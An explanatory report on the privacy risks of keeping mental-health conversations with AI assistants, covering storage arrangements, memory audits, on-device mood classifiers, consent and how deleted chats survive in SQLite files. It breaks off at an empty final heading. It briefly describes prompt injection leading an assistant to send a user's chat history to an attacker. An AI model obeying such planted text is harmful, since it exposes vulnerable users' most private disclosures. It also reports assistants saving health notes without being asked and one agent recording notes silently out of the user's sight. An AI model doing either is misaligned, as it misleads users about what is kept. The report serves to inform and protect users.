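# Privacy risks of keeping mental-health conversations with AI assistants on personal devices

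## What is stored, where it is kept and who might read it

An AI assistant is a program that people talk to in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, which is software that produces text in reply to text. AI assistants include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, companion apps, and agents that carry out tasks on a computer. People use them for recipes and cover letters, and many also tell them about depression, panic, trauma and thoughts of suicide.

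Most assistants save the conversation history, which is the text both sides wrote. Many also keep an assistant memory, which is a set of short notes about the user that the program draws from conversations and reuses later. Some software adds scores or labels, such as a mood rating or a risk flag. The mental-state record is everything stored that shows a person's mental health over time, including the history, the memory and any such scores or labels. How private it is depends on where copies are kept and who can access them.

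### How many people talk to assistants about mental health

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary considerably with who is surveyed and what they are asked. In a February 2026 survey of US adults, 10% said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they use them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). The title of Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* indicates that young adults are more likely to use chatbots for emotional support.

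The share is higher among people who already use generative AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adult users had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had done so. Part of the gap between this study and Pew's survey arises because Pew also counted adults who never use a chatbot.

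About as many young Americans ask chatbots for mental-health advice as see a professional. According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. In the same survey of 1,009 respondents, conducted in November 2025, 19.8% had received counseling from a mental health professional. Nearly 43% of the chatbot users sought such advice at least monthly, and 63% had told nobody about it.

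Figures from the companies themselves are scarcer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts the number of weekly users at more than one billion. If the 2025 rates still hold, that is at least 1.5 million people a week in the first group and 700,000 in the second. OpenAI warned that the rates could change materially as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on estimates of rare events.

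OpenAI made the estimates by analyzing real conversations, which it could do only because its systems can read them.

### Where the model runs and where the record lies

Where the language model runs and where the conversation is stored are separate choices that are easy to confuse. With on-device inference, the model runs on the user's own phone or computer; otherwise it runs on a company's servers. The record of the conversation may be kept in files on the user's device (on-device storage) or on a company's servers (cloud storage). An app can keep every conversation on a phone and still send each message to a data center for an answer. Even when a model runs entirely on a laptop, its chats may be saved in a folder that a backup service copies to the cloud.

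A model needs readable text to generate a reply and does not retain the chat between messages, so an app usually sends the earlier part of the conversation with each new message. If the model runs in the cloud, adding a message to a months-old chat saved on the device will typically send the earlier messages to the cloud again.

The simplest case is a language model that runs on the user's own device. LM Studio is a desktop program for running downloaded models. According to its notes on working offline, nothing the user types into a chat leaves the device once the model is downloaded. The program saves conversations as plain-text JSON files in an ordinary folder under the user's home directory.

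ChatGPT keeps chats in the user's account until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the user's identity or must keep them longer for security or legal reasons.

Other services combine a cloud model with storage on the device. Duck.ai, a chat service from the search company DuckDuckGo, saves chats on the user's device by default. According to DuckDuckGo's *Is my Duck.ai chat history private?*, neither the company nor the model providers can access that history. Users who want their chats on several devices can switch on sync, which stores a copy on DuckDuckGo's server under end-to-end encryption. With this kind of encryption, only the user's own devices hold the keys, so the company storing the data cannot read it.

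Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, syncs chat history by default for users with an account. According to Proton's *Lumo privacy*, the models run on the company's own servers, which erase each question and answer after replying. The history stays on the device, and Proton keeps a copy under what it calls zero-access encryption, meaning that only the account holder can open it.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Where the record lies | Example |
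|---|---|---|---|
| Local model, local record | The user's computer | Files on that computer | LM Studio with a downloaded model |
| Cloud model, local copy | Company servers | The user's browser or app | Duck.ai from DuckDuckGo, default settings |
| Cloud only | Company servers | The user's account on company servers | ChatGPT from OpenAI |
| Device plus encrypted sync | Company servers | The user's devices, plus a server copy the company cannot read | Lumo from Proton; Duck.ai with sync on |

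Some products fit more than one row. For instance, the Siri app that Apple (2026) announced in June syncs conversation history through iCloud and uses models both on the device and on Apple's servers.

In three of the four arrangements, the user's words have to leave the device to get an answer, however well the company protects the saved copy. The device's security matters in all four, because even when the record is stored only in the cloud, the phone or laptop normally holds an access token, a stored credential that lets an app into the user's online account without a new login. Someone who copies a working token may be able to open the whole history from another machine.

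### Why this record is unusually sensitive

A leak of mental-health conversations is harder to remedy than a leak of card numbers or passwords, which can be replaced. Someone who learns from a leaked chat that a colleague once planned suicide will still know it, whatever security measures follow.

The record also grows without anyone planning it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her conversations with ChatGPT ran to nearly 1,800 pages. She used it mostly as a personal assistant, for recipes, her résumé and a name for a puppy. She also gave it a prompt, popular on Reddit, that told it to act as a therapist called Harry. Over several months she asked it about psychiatric drugs, doses and sleep, and told it about suicidal thoughts that her parents, her closest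 friend and her human therapist knew nothing about.

A chat log holds the person's own words, often with the date, whereas a therapist's notes are a professional's summary, kept in a file that everyone involved recognizes as medical. The log sits in the same list as chats about everyday things like recipes, so somebody looking for a cover letter could come across it. It may also hold things that the person has never told another person. This is a realistic worry because many of the young people in RAND's survey had told no one that they used a chatbot for their mental health.

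Stored conversations also contain information about other people. A user describing a bad month may mention a husband's drinking or a sister who has stopped calling, and neither relative agreed to be included. The record can be wrong about them and about the user, who may have exaggerated or asked a question on behalf of a friend. A stranger reading the log later has no good way to tell what is accurate.

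All this makes the record useful to anyone who wants leverage. A criminal can threaten to send it to the victim's family. An employer in a dispute over sick leave could search it for signs that the employee was unfit for the job or was exaggerating. In a custody case, one parent's lawyer could quote what the other parent wrote on their worst night as evidence of how they usually are.

Users tend to underestimate the privacy risks. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults who used general chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Participants mistakenly believed that the rules protecting conversations with a licensed therapist, such as the US health privacy law HIPAA, also covered their chats. They confused the chatbot's human-like empathy with human-like accountability. They also valued emotional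 disclosures less than financial details or location data, which the researchers call "intangible vulnerability".

The study had only 21 participants, too few to show how common these beliefs are. But they came from an online platform whose members tend to be younger and more comfortable with technology than the general public, so other users are unlikely to be much better informed.

### An invented user

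Joanna is a hypothetical user in a fairly ordinary situation. She is 41, keeps the books for a building firm, and is separated from the father of her nine-year-old son. For a year she has talked to an AI assistant about depression, mostly at night on her phone and sometimes on her laptop. Both devices are signed in to the same account.

She has told the assistant about the weeks when she could hardly get up, and about the antidepressant she stopped taking without telling her doctor. She has complained about her manager by name. On two nights she wrote that she did not want to be alive. The same list of chats holds a question about a tax form and several about a school costume. The assistant has also accumulated notes about her, which she has never looked at. She does not know which of the four storage arrangements she has.

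### Who might read it

Some people could read Joanna's chats remotely. Criminals can infect her laptop with an infostealer, malware that copies valuable files and credentials and sends them to its operators. They are probably after passwords and bank logins and may find the chats by accident, but they can still demand money to keep the chats private. An attacker may also use prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page, message or file that the assistant reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. If the assistant can both read Joanna's chat history and send messages, the planted text could make it send the history to the attacker.

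A thief who takes Joanna's phone from a café table most likely wants to sell it, but if the phone is unlocked at the time, the thief can see whatever she could.

People close to a user need less skill to read her conversations than a stranger would. A former partner may still know the passcode and have a reason to look, and a child may borrow the laptop. If the user is a teenager, the most likely reader is a parent, who may mean well but may also be the person the teenager least wanted to tell.

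A chat log can reach several people without any break-in, as Rottenberg's did. Months after her death, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found the conversations. Her mother, a journalist who now campaigns for changes in the AI industry, read them and gave them to NPR, which showed them to a psychologist for comment. Each step had a serious purpose, but no one could ask Rottenberg whether she agreed to it.

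Joanna's employer might be able to read her conversations if she uses a work computer or lets the firm install management software on her own computer. Police may seize a device in an investigation or seek the conversations from the company that holds the account. A court can order either side in a lawsuit to hand over material, so Joanna could be ordered to hand over her conversations in a custody case.

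The company behind the assistant can read any text it holds and can decrypt. Usually software does the reading, but sometimes people do. OpenAI's optional Trusted Contact feature lets ChatGPT alert someone the user has chosen. The company told NPR that a small team of trained people reviews the situation before any alert goes out. The alert gives only a general reason and leaves out the conversation. For a user in danger, this may be worth the loss of privacy, but it means company staff can learn about the crisis before the contact does.

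### What a threat model is

No single protection stops all of these people, so security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of which attackers a protection should stop and which it does not address. Calling chats "private" means little without specifying who cannot read them. DuckDuckGo tells users that their saved chats are private and that neither it nor the model providers can access them. This promise is useful, but it does not protect Joanna from a former partner who knows her passcode.

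Each of the common protections is designed for different threats. Encryption at rest scrambles stored files so that nobody can read them without a key. It works well if a thief takes a laptop that is switched off. Once Joanna has logged in, however, the system unlocks the files for her and for the programs running under her account, which can include an infostealer.

A sandbox is an operating-system restriction that stops one app from reading another app's files. Phones sandbox nearly every app, but many desktop programs run without a sandbox, so malware may be able to reach the same conversation more easily on a laptop than on a phone. An enclave is a part of a chip or system, isolated from ordinary programs, that holds keys or handles secret data. It can keep malware from copying a key, but it doesn't protect text that the assistant has already decrypted and displayed.

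End-to-end encryption prevents the company, and anyone who breaks into its servers or serves it with a court order, from reading saved conversations. A cloud model still has to process each message in readable form to answer it. Encryption also doesn't keep out someone holding one of the user's unlocked devices, because those devices have the keys.

The best arrangement therefore depends on who Joanna is worried might read her chats. If she is worried about the company, or about someone demanding the chats from it, running the model and storing the chats on her own laptop removes most of the problem. If she is worried about her former partner, that setup leaves a year of conversations in a folder he may be able to open, so a cloud account with its own password, which she signs out of each night, could serve her better.

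## How the record is made and what users agree to

Joanna wrote only part of her mental-state record. Software produced the rest by saving her chats and deriving notes, a search index and sometimes a score from them. She has seen almost none of what the software produced, so it is hard to say that she agreed to it.

### From a typed message to a profile

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, keeps its records in ordinary files. According to *Memory System*, an unofficial guide to the program, OpenClaw saves transcripts of past conversations in a folder under the user's home directory and adds running notes to a dated file each day. It writes facts, decisions and preferences that seem likely to matter for longer to a file called MEMORY.md, which it also reads.

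OpenClaw takes some of its notes out of the user's sight. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw condenses the earlier part of a long conversation. Just before doing so, it prompts the model to save anything worth keeping. According to documentation on OpenClaw Lab, this step is silent by default because the prompt includes a code that stops any reply from reaching the user.

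The program then builds a searchable index of the notes. It cuts them into short passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, so a search for "depression" can find a note that Joanna could hardly get up, even though they share no words. OpenClaw switches the index on by default. Unless the user has set up a local model to create the embeddings, OpenClaw gets them from an outside service, so the text of notes stored on a laptop may leave the laptop.

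Daily notes count for less in searches as they age, with their weight halving every 30 days. The text itself stays in the file.

ChatGPT goes through similar steps on OpenAI's servers. In its original design, called saved memories, the model wrote short notes during a chat using an internal tool named "bio". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the company's move away from this design. Since April 2025, a background process has gone through users' past chats and compiled what seems useful, even when users haven't asked ChatGPT to remember anything. A more capable version, which OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026, also revises notes as time passes, so a note about a planned trip to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026.

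Dates of this kind matter more when they concern someone's health. The table shows what a memory system could produce from five of Joanna's chats. Both Joanna and the entries are invented.

| Date | What Joanna types | What the assistant might note |
|---|---|---|
| January 12 | Asks for a polite email to say she will be late again, because she could hardly get up | Has trouble getting up and is often late for work |
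| March 3 | Asks whether stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause headaches | Stopped taking her antidepressant around March 1 |
| April 20 | Asks how to word a complaint about her manager, Colin | Is in conflict with her manager, Colin |
| May 9, 1:40 a.m. | Writes that she does not want to be alive | Had suicidal thoughts in May |
| June 2 | Asks which tax form a separated parent should use | Is separated, with a son aged nine |

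A background process could combine the notes into a short profile: a separated mother, often late for work, who stopped her medication in March and was suicidal by May. Joanna typed each of these details but never put them together. Their order also suggests that each event caused the next, which she did not say and which may be wrong. Her former partner's lawyer might need days to find all this in a year of chats about recipes and school costumes, but could read the profile in ten seconds.

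### What two audits found in ChatGPT's memory

Two research groups have examined real ChatGPT memories, using histories that users exported and donated. The larger audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), was published from Rutgers University in September 2026. It used archives that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had uploaded that February. The sample contained 179,057 conversations from 1,057 adults, after users with ten messages or fewer were excluded. Two thirds of these adults were men, and more than three quarters were under 35.

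The researchers ran an open language model, Llama 3.3, offline to sort each conversation into one of seven categories of health information and score its privacy risk from 1 to 5. A named hospital or doctor scores 4. Patient record numbers and stigmatized conditions score 5, with the latter covering mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections and substance use. Two people checked 200 of the model's decisions and judged 94% of them correct.

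By this method, 21.31% of the conversations contained personal health information, broadly defined. In about 40% of those conversations, the main disclosure was the user's age, sex or occupation, given as background to a health question, and in another quarter it was diet, exercise, sleep or supplements. Active symptoms made up 16.02% and stigmatized conditions 8.13%. The researchers told the model to treat any symptom as the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so some symptoms probably belong to relatives and friends.

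The archives also held 7,051 memory entries from 766 of the users. To find out whether users had asked for them, Zaman and Hoque searched the message just before each entry for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. They found such a request for 4.64% of the entries, and ChatGPT had saved the other 95.36% without one.

The second audit, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found almost the same figure among quite different people. It studied 80 users, nearly all in the United States and Europe, and found that 96% of 2,050 memory entries were saved without a request from the user. Both research teams identified requests by searching for set phrases, so they will have missed requests in unusual wording, but this probably explains only a small part of the result.

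In its account of dreaming, OpenAI wrote that saved memories in its old system relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip. The audits indicate, however, that ordinary conversation was usually enough for the system to save a memory.

When OpenAI announced the memory feature in February 2024, it also said that it had taken steps to steer ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asked, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). An OpenAI help page says much the same, and adds that ChatGPT tells users when it saves or updates a memory. Yet Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of their participants, and when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature, the notice did not always appear. OpenAI's current memory FAQ is closer to what the audits found. It says that sensitive information may appear in memory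 if users share it, as Garimella points out in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*

### Does memory favor the riskiest facts?

Zaman and Hoque's tables do not support their further claim that memory "disproportionately retains high-risk diagnostic traits". High-risk scores (4 or 5) went to 3.62% of conversations and 3.63% of memory entries. The archives held about one memory entry for every 25 conversations, and the ratio of high-risk entries to high-risk conversations was about the same.

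The results by category are more mixed. The table below shows each category as a share of everything in the archives and as a share of the health disclosures alone. Some of the percentages are calculated from the audit's counts.

| Type of information | All conversations | All memory entries | Health conversations | Health memory entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stigmatized conditions | 1.7% | 1.9% | 8.13% | 4.66% |
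| Active symptoms | 3.4% | 1.8% | 16.02% | 4.31% |
| Named hospitals or doctors | 1.8% | 2.7% | 8.57% | 6.45% |
| Patient record numbers and similar | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.35% |

Stigmatized conditions, which matter most to someone like Joanna, fall by almost half as a share of health disclosures but stay about level as a share of everything. Active symptoms fall on both measures. Only record numbers and similar identifiers rise on both, and that result is based on 68 memory entries.

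The audit may also overstate how much memory concentrates health information. Zaman and Hoque report health information in 41.11% of memory entries, about twice the share for conversations. But 81.69% of the entries received the lowest risk score, which the researchers' scoring guide reserves for text with no personal health data. At least 1,608 of the 2,899 entries counted as containing health information must therefore have received that score. Many of these are probably plain notes of a user's age or job.

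The audit better supports a concern about what happens to facts after the assistant saves them. One entry, whose identifying details the researchers changed, describes a 52-year-old who runs a family farm and attends a local rehabilitation program for severe depression. It lists age, work, location and diagnosis in one line. In a chat, these facts might be many messages apart, next to the question that explains why the person mentioned them. The entry has no end date, so a reader cannot tell whether the depression has passed. Examples like this show that such entries exist, but not how common they are.

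Dash and colleagues classed 52% of the memory entries as psychological, using a scheme that covers wishes, plans, beliefs and feelings, which is much wider than mental health. Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded a wish, preference or goal, and only 14% an emotion. One was a note that the user's hair looks like a basket of bananas. Others were much more intimate, such as notes that the user has felt lonely despite having friends and family, or fears failure in career decisions.

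Most of the notes were accurate. Dash and colleagues used another language model to judge them and found that 77% restated or summarized something the user had said and 14% followed logically from it. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, although some of those may have come from uploaded files that the judge could not access. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but if someone asked about bipolar disorder because they were worried about a sister, the same kind of guess would record the diagnosis as their own.

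Both audits studied an older design that stored memories in the cloud. They don't measure what an assistant such as OpenClaw writes to a laptop, or what ChatGPT's newer background process compiles. Repeating them would also be difficult. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026, ChatGPT showed users a summary by default instead of the separate entries, and its data export no longer seemed to include the entries.

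### Scores and labels made on a phone

A note records roughly what a user said. Some software also estimates the user's mental state, and small language models can now do this on a phone.

In *Menta*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) built one such model by training Qwen-3, a general model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on Reddit posts already labelled for stress, depression or suicide risk. The training adjusted only about 0.1% of the parameters. To classify a new post, the software prompts the model to act as a psychologist and answer with a single number, such as 0 for "not stressed" or 1 for "stressed". The finished model takes up 2.33 gigabytes and runs offline on an iPhone 15 Pro Max.

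A model can look accurate by giving the most common answer every time. If 73 of 100 posts show minimal depression, a program that always answers "minimal" is right 73% of the time and misses everyone who is depressed. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained Menta partly on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rates for each label:

balanced accuracy = (hit rate for label 1 + hit rate for label 2 + … + hit rate for label C) ÷ C

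Here C is the number of labels. With four levels of depression, the program that always outputs "minimal" has hit rates of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, so it scores 25%.

The next table compares Menta's ordinary accuracy with that of a program that always gives the most common answer, calculated from the make-up of the datasets.

| What the model predicts | Menta's accuracy | Always giving the most common answer |
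|---|---|---|
| Stress, yes or no | 82% | 52% |
| Depression, yes or no | 80% | 73% |
| Depression, four levels | 75% | 73% |
| Suicidal thoughts, yes or no | 60% | 51% |
| Suicide risk, yes or no | 51% | 78% |
| Suicide risk, five levels | 35% | 34% |

Menta is useful for detecting stress but of little use for suicide risk, where it gets about half of the yes-or-no cases wrong. That error rate somewhat understates Menta's performance, because the model was trained not to default to the most common answer. Its balanced accuracy averages 56% across the six tasks, compared with about 41% for random guessing. This is still far too low for a label as serious as "at risk of suicide". Two larger models trained for the same tasks reached 73% and 87% on the yes-or-no suicide-risk task.

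Small models can do some of this without special training. In *Beyond Scale*, Jia, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested five general models small enough for local use on the same six tasks. They scored each model from 0 to 1, combining the share of true cases it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. On the yes-or-no tasks, the small models averaged 0.64 and three larger models averaged 0.66. The gap was this small because two of the larger models were fairly weak. GPT-4, the strongest, averaged about 0.76. Both small and large models did far worse at judging severity.

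Software can estimate a user's stress without using their words. In *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction*, Soyebo, Donawa and colleagues (2026) ran models of 0.6 to 2 billion parameters on iPhones and iPads. The models estimated stress on a scale from 1 to 5 using data such as steps, resting heart rate and sleep, and in some tests people's own ratings of mood and fatigue. The better models were typically off by about half a point, and the smallest took less than half a second to respond. The data came from only 16 people, too few to show how well the method would work for the public.

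All three papers present local models as a way to protect privacy. If the model runs on Joanna's phone, no company has to receive her words to analyze them. But the analysis creates new information. Once an app stores a label such as "severe depression, May 9", which Joanna never typed, anyone who can open the app's files can read it. A year of such labels would fit in a file smaller than a photograph, and a reader could sort them by date or severity to find her worst week.

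Errors make the problem worse. A former partner who finds "suicide risk: yes" in a log probably won't know that the model is wrong about as often as it is right. If he found the chat itself, he could read what the user wrote and judge for himself.

Zhang and colleagues describe their approach as screening without storing personal data, yet their diagram ends with a step labeled "meta log saving". A log of predictions on one person's phone is personal data about that person. An app could show each result once and discard it, but then it could not show whether someone is getting better or worse, which is a large part of the reason to monitor mental health. Processing the text on the phone therefore does not determine what happens to the result.

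### What valid consent requires

Medical and research ethics offer a well-established test for consent. People must understand what they are agreeing to, be in a condition to decide, decide freely, agree to a particular use of their information, and be able to change their minds later. Laws make parts of this test binding, but it also helps in judging whether an agreement means anything to the person who gave it.

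The 21 interviews that Kwesi and colleagues held in August and September 2024 suggest that many people who use chatbots for mental health support do not understand how companies handle their chats or which privacy protections apply. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. Seventeen participants had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they wrote, and thirteen said that they never read privacy policies. Seven thought that HIPAA covered their chats. One of them, who had always signed confidentiality papers with her therapists, assumed that the ChatGPT terms she clicked to accept contained something similar.

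A user's click is poor evidence of consent if she thought she was agreeing to terms that included a therapist's duty of confidentiality. The terms of a general chatbot do not create that duty.

Other participants knew more and took precautions. Ten withheld or disguised details, or used technical measures such as a VPN. One woman asked the chatbot to treat her troubles as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. This kind of rewording can work for a single question. Dash and colleagues trained models to do it automatically, for example by turning a user's statement that they need to quit cannabis into a general question about ways to quit. More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user. Rewording is harder to keep up over months of conversation, and Kwesi and colleagues expected most of their participants' precautions to be inadequate.

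Some people do understand what they are agreeing to. Five participants shared freely because they hoped their experiences would help improve AI or benefit others. One said she did not want other people to go through what she had. It would be condescending to treat her decision as a mistake just because a more cautious person would have decided otherwise.

It is less clear whether the participants chose freely. About half said professional care was too expensive or otherwise out of reach. One, a transgender woman in a rural area, had few therapists nearby and bad experiences with those she had seen. AI companies did not cause the shortage of therapists, but when the alternative is no help at all, accepting the terms is weak evidence that a person is content with them.

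### Does agreement cover later inferences?

It is reasonable to argue that users who agree to memory also agree to the assistant drawing conclusions about them. People use memory because they want responses suited to them, which requires such conclusions. A user who mentions being vegetarian will be glad to get suitable recipes a month later. Friends and therapists also draw conclusions without asking for consent to each one.

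The argument is strongest when the conclusion is close to what the person said and serves the purpose they had in mind. It gets weaker as the software changes. Someone who accepted ChatGPT's memory feature in April 2024 agreed to let it keep a list of short notes. A year later the system could draw on that person's past chats in the background, and by mid-2026 this process had become the basis of the feature. OpenAI announced these changes and offered a switch, but users wrote their older chats with a different system in mind and may not remember what is in them.

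Terms of use can also treat information differently once software has processed it. In the privacy terms for its health feature, OpenAI says it does not train its foundation models or target ads on data synced from connected health accounts. But depending on the user's settings, it may use conversations that refer to those data, and content derived from them, to improve its models. A careful reader can follow this distinction, but most of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed would never have opened the page.

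Joanna's choice to save her chats can fairly be read as agreement to see them again and to have the assistant use them in its answers. If she knowingly left memory on, she probably also agreed to notes that repeat what she said. But a depression score is a new claim about her health, made by a system with a known error rate, and she has had no chance to say whether she wants one. An app that produces such scores should ask for separate permission.

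### Consent in a crisis

Although most of the 21 participants did not know what happened to their information, none wanted to stop using their chatbot. Seven said that the relief they felt mattered more than a distant risk. Kwesi and colleagues call these choices "emergency privacy trade-offs", in which an urgent psychological need takes priority over possible later harm. They cite earlier research in which people with even moderate anxiety or depression looked for less information before acting. The interviews relied on what people remembered and reported, so they show how users explain their choices but not how someone decides during a panic attack.

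In a larger follow-up study by the same research group at Duke University, *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 354 US users of chatbots for emotional support assessed nine privacy and security controls. Many did not fully understand what local-only processing or opting out of model training does with their data. They also recognized that extra login steps protect them but found these steps too burdensome when in distress, so an available, well-meant control can still fail when people disclose the most.

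People in distress can still be capable of making decisions, and many people with depression make sound ones every day. An assistant that refused to talk to anyone in crisis until they were calm would do more harm than a badly kept record. But the software usually combines the decision to ask for help with the decision to keep a record of the conversation. At 1:40 in the morning, Joanna can validly decide that she wants an answer, while the decision about whether the assistant should keep that exchange for years and build notes on it could wait until she has slept. In most assistants, a default setting determines this in advance, and she may have accepted it on a day when she wanted help with a cover letter.

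### How users withdraw consent

Taking back a disclosure is difficult when the same fact is stored in several forms. For example, users can tell ChatGPT not to mention something again, but according to OpenAI, this reduces future references and does not delete the original source. Another option deletes the remembered information shown in the memory summary and turns memory off, but leaves past chats in place. The summary may not include everything that memory can draw on, so Joanna could find no mention of the antidepressant there and wrongly conclude that ChatGPT could no longer access it.

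To withdraw a single disclosure, she would need to delete the chat and any note drawn from it. With OpenClaw, she would have to find the transcript, the daily note, the line in MEMORY.md and the index entry, and few bookkeepers know about the index. A mood app may also hold a score. Some copies can remain even after she uses the delete controls correctly.

In the study of 354 people, the ability to delete conversations was the most popular kind of control, but participants doubted that the system would really delete them. People who do not believe they can take something back have less reason to go through the settings at all. Five participants in the earlier interviews had already given up on protecting themselves for much the same reason.

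Withdrawal also cannot reverse past uses of the record. By the time a user deletes a note, the assistant may already have based an answer on it, or a relative may have read it.

### Minors and people who never agreed

The interviews and both memory audits covered only adults, so they offer no direct evidence on what assistants record about children and teenagers. This gap matters because many young people in RAND's survey asked chatbots for mental-health advice.

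Parents usually consent on behalf of minors. This works badly for a 15-year-old who is writing about an abusive stepfather, or about being gay in a family that would not accept it. Asking for a parent's permission may itself reveal that the teenager wants help. But a 12-year-old is unlikely to understand what a background process could infer from several years of chats. A single rule for everyone under 18 will therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others.

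A profile started when someone is 13 can still exist when they begin their first job. Even if a parent validly agreed to it, the person it describes never did, and as an adult should get to decide whether to keep it.

People who appear in someone else's chats, such as Joanna's son and her manager, have no say. Software can also attach facts to the wrong person. The Rutgers researchers' instruction to treat a symptom as the user's own unless told otherwise is a sensible shortcut in a study of 179,057 conversations, but in one person's memory file, the same assumption could lead software to record a brother's addiction as the user's.

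Requiring consent from everyone a user mentions would be unreasonable. People have always discussed their families with friends and therapists and written about them in diaries, and Joanna cannot describe her separation without mentioning the man she separated from. It is more useful to ask how much the assistant needs to keep. It needs details of what Colin did that week to help her write a complaint, but it does not need to keep a lasting note with his name in it.

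An assistant may have to keep a record of a person in order to follow a request not to mention them. In its account of the new memory system, OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of an instruction that ChatGPT should follow in later chats.

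## Files, copies and what deletion leaves behind

When someone deletes a chat with an AI assistant, it disappears from the app's list. By then the app, its database, the operating system and the person's other devices may each have copied the text, and deleting the chat may remove only some of those copies.

Digital forensics specialists, who recover evidence from devices, have tested how well deletion works by entering known conversations into an app, deleting some of them, and searching the device for what is left. They write mainly for investigators, but users can also learn from their results how far to rely on a delete button.

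### Where the copies come from

Most of the copies exist for good reasons that have nothing to do with the user's privacy.

| Copy | Why it exists | What usually removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Main database or chat file | Lets the app show the conversation again | The app's delete button |
| Database journal | Protects the database if the device fails while saving | Later writes, or a proper shutdown of the database |
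| Crash and debug logs | Help developers find faults | A limit on size or age, if the developer set one |
| Search index | Finds old passages quickly | A fresh round of indexing, or a separate deletion |
| Notifications | Show a reply when the app is closed | The user, or the system after a time |
| Device backup | Replaces files after loss or damage | Newer backups, often weeks or months later |
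| Other signed-in devices | Make the conversation available everywhere | The next sync |

Attachments can also leave several copies. In LM Studio, a desktop program for running downloaded models, a user can attach a document and ask questions about it. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) reports that the program may then keep a copy of the file, the text extracted from it, and a set of short passages for searching. If Joanna attached a letter from her psychiatrist, her laptop could hold three versions of it besides the original.

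A notification copies text from the app to the operating system. If a companion app sends "Are you feeling better than last night?", the phone may show the message on the lock screen and pass it to a watch. Android also has an optional history of the past day's notifications, and deleting the chat may not clear it.

Backups keep old versions of files on purpose. If Joanna's laptop makes a backup on May 10 and she deletes the chat on May 11, the May 10 version still contains it. The backup software can't distinguish a deliberate deletion from a mistake. If she later restores that version to a new laptop, the chat will be back in her list. On phones, developers can exclude an app's files from backups, so a backup may include chats from one app but not from another.

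Cloud services also spread copies across devices. If an assistant keeps chats in an online account, as ChatGPT does, what a user types on their phone will also appear on their laptop. Deleting the chat removes it from the account, but a device that has been offline since the deletion may still hold text it downloaded earlier.

### How a deleted message survives in a database

Many apps keep their chats in SQLite, a database program that runs inside the app. SQLite divides the database file into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, enough for a few long messages. If the battery died while SQLite was overwriting a page, the page could be left with a mix of old and new data. SQLite has two ways of preventing this, and both make extra copies of pages.

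The older method uses a rollback journal. Before SQLite changes a page, it copies the original page to a separate file so that it can undo a failed change. Deleting Joanna's message therefore creates another copy of the page that contains it. SQLite normally deletes the journal once the change succeeds, but deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, so the text can stay on the drive until something else overwrites it.

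Many apps use a newer method, the write-ahead log. SQLite first writes the new version of each changed page to a second file, not to the database. When the app needs a page, SQLite looks for the latest version in this log and reads the database only if the log has none. Now and then it copies the latest versions into the database, a step called a checkpoint. The table shows what happens to a message that Joanna sends and deletes on the same night.

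| Event | Main database | Write-ahead log | Joanna's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sends the message | Old page, without the message | Version 1, with the message | Message visible |
| She deletes it | Old page, without the message | Version 1, plus version 2 with the message marked as deleted | Message gone |
| SQLite runs a checkpoint | Version 2 | Both versions still in the file | Message gone |
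| She has more chats | Newer pages | New versions gradually overwrite the old ones | Message gone |

When a user deletes a chat, SQLite does not immediately erase the old version from its write-ahead log. The old version stays there until new data overwrites it. SQLite starts writing from the beginning of the log again after a checkpoint, which by default comes after about 1,000 pages, or roughly four megabytes. It takes a lot of typing to produce that much data. If the user deletes the chat and then stops using the app, the old version could remain for months. SQLite normally deletes the log when the app closes the database properly, but phones often shut apps down before they can do that.

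An older message that a checkpoint has already moved into the database can also survive deletion there. When SQLite deletes an entry, it may only mark the space as free and leave the text in place until it needs the room. Murtuza notes that investigators can recover deleted chats from this free space as well as from journals and logs. SQLite has a setting that overwrites deleted text with zeros, and some versions turn it on by default. But the setting doesn't remove earlier page versions from the write-ahead log, so developers have to empty the log too.

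### What six companion apps left behind

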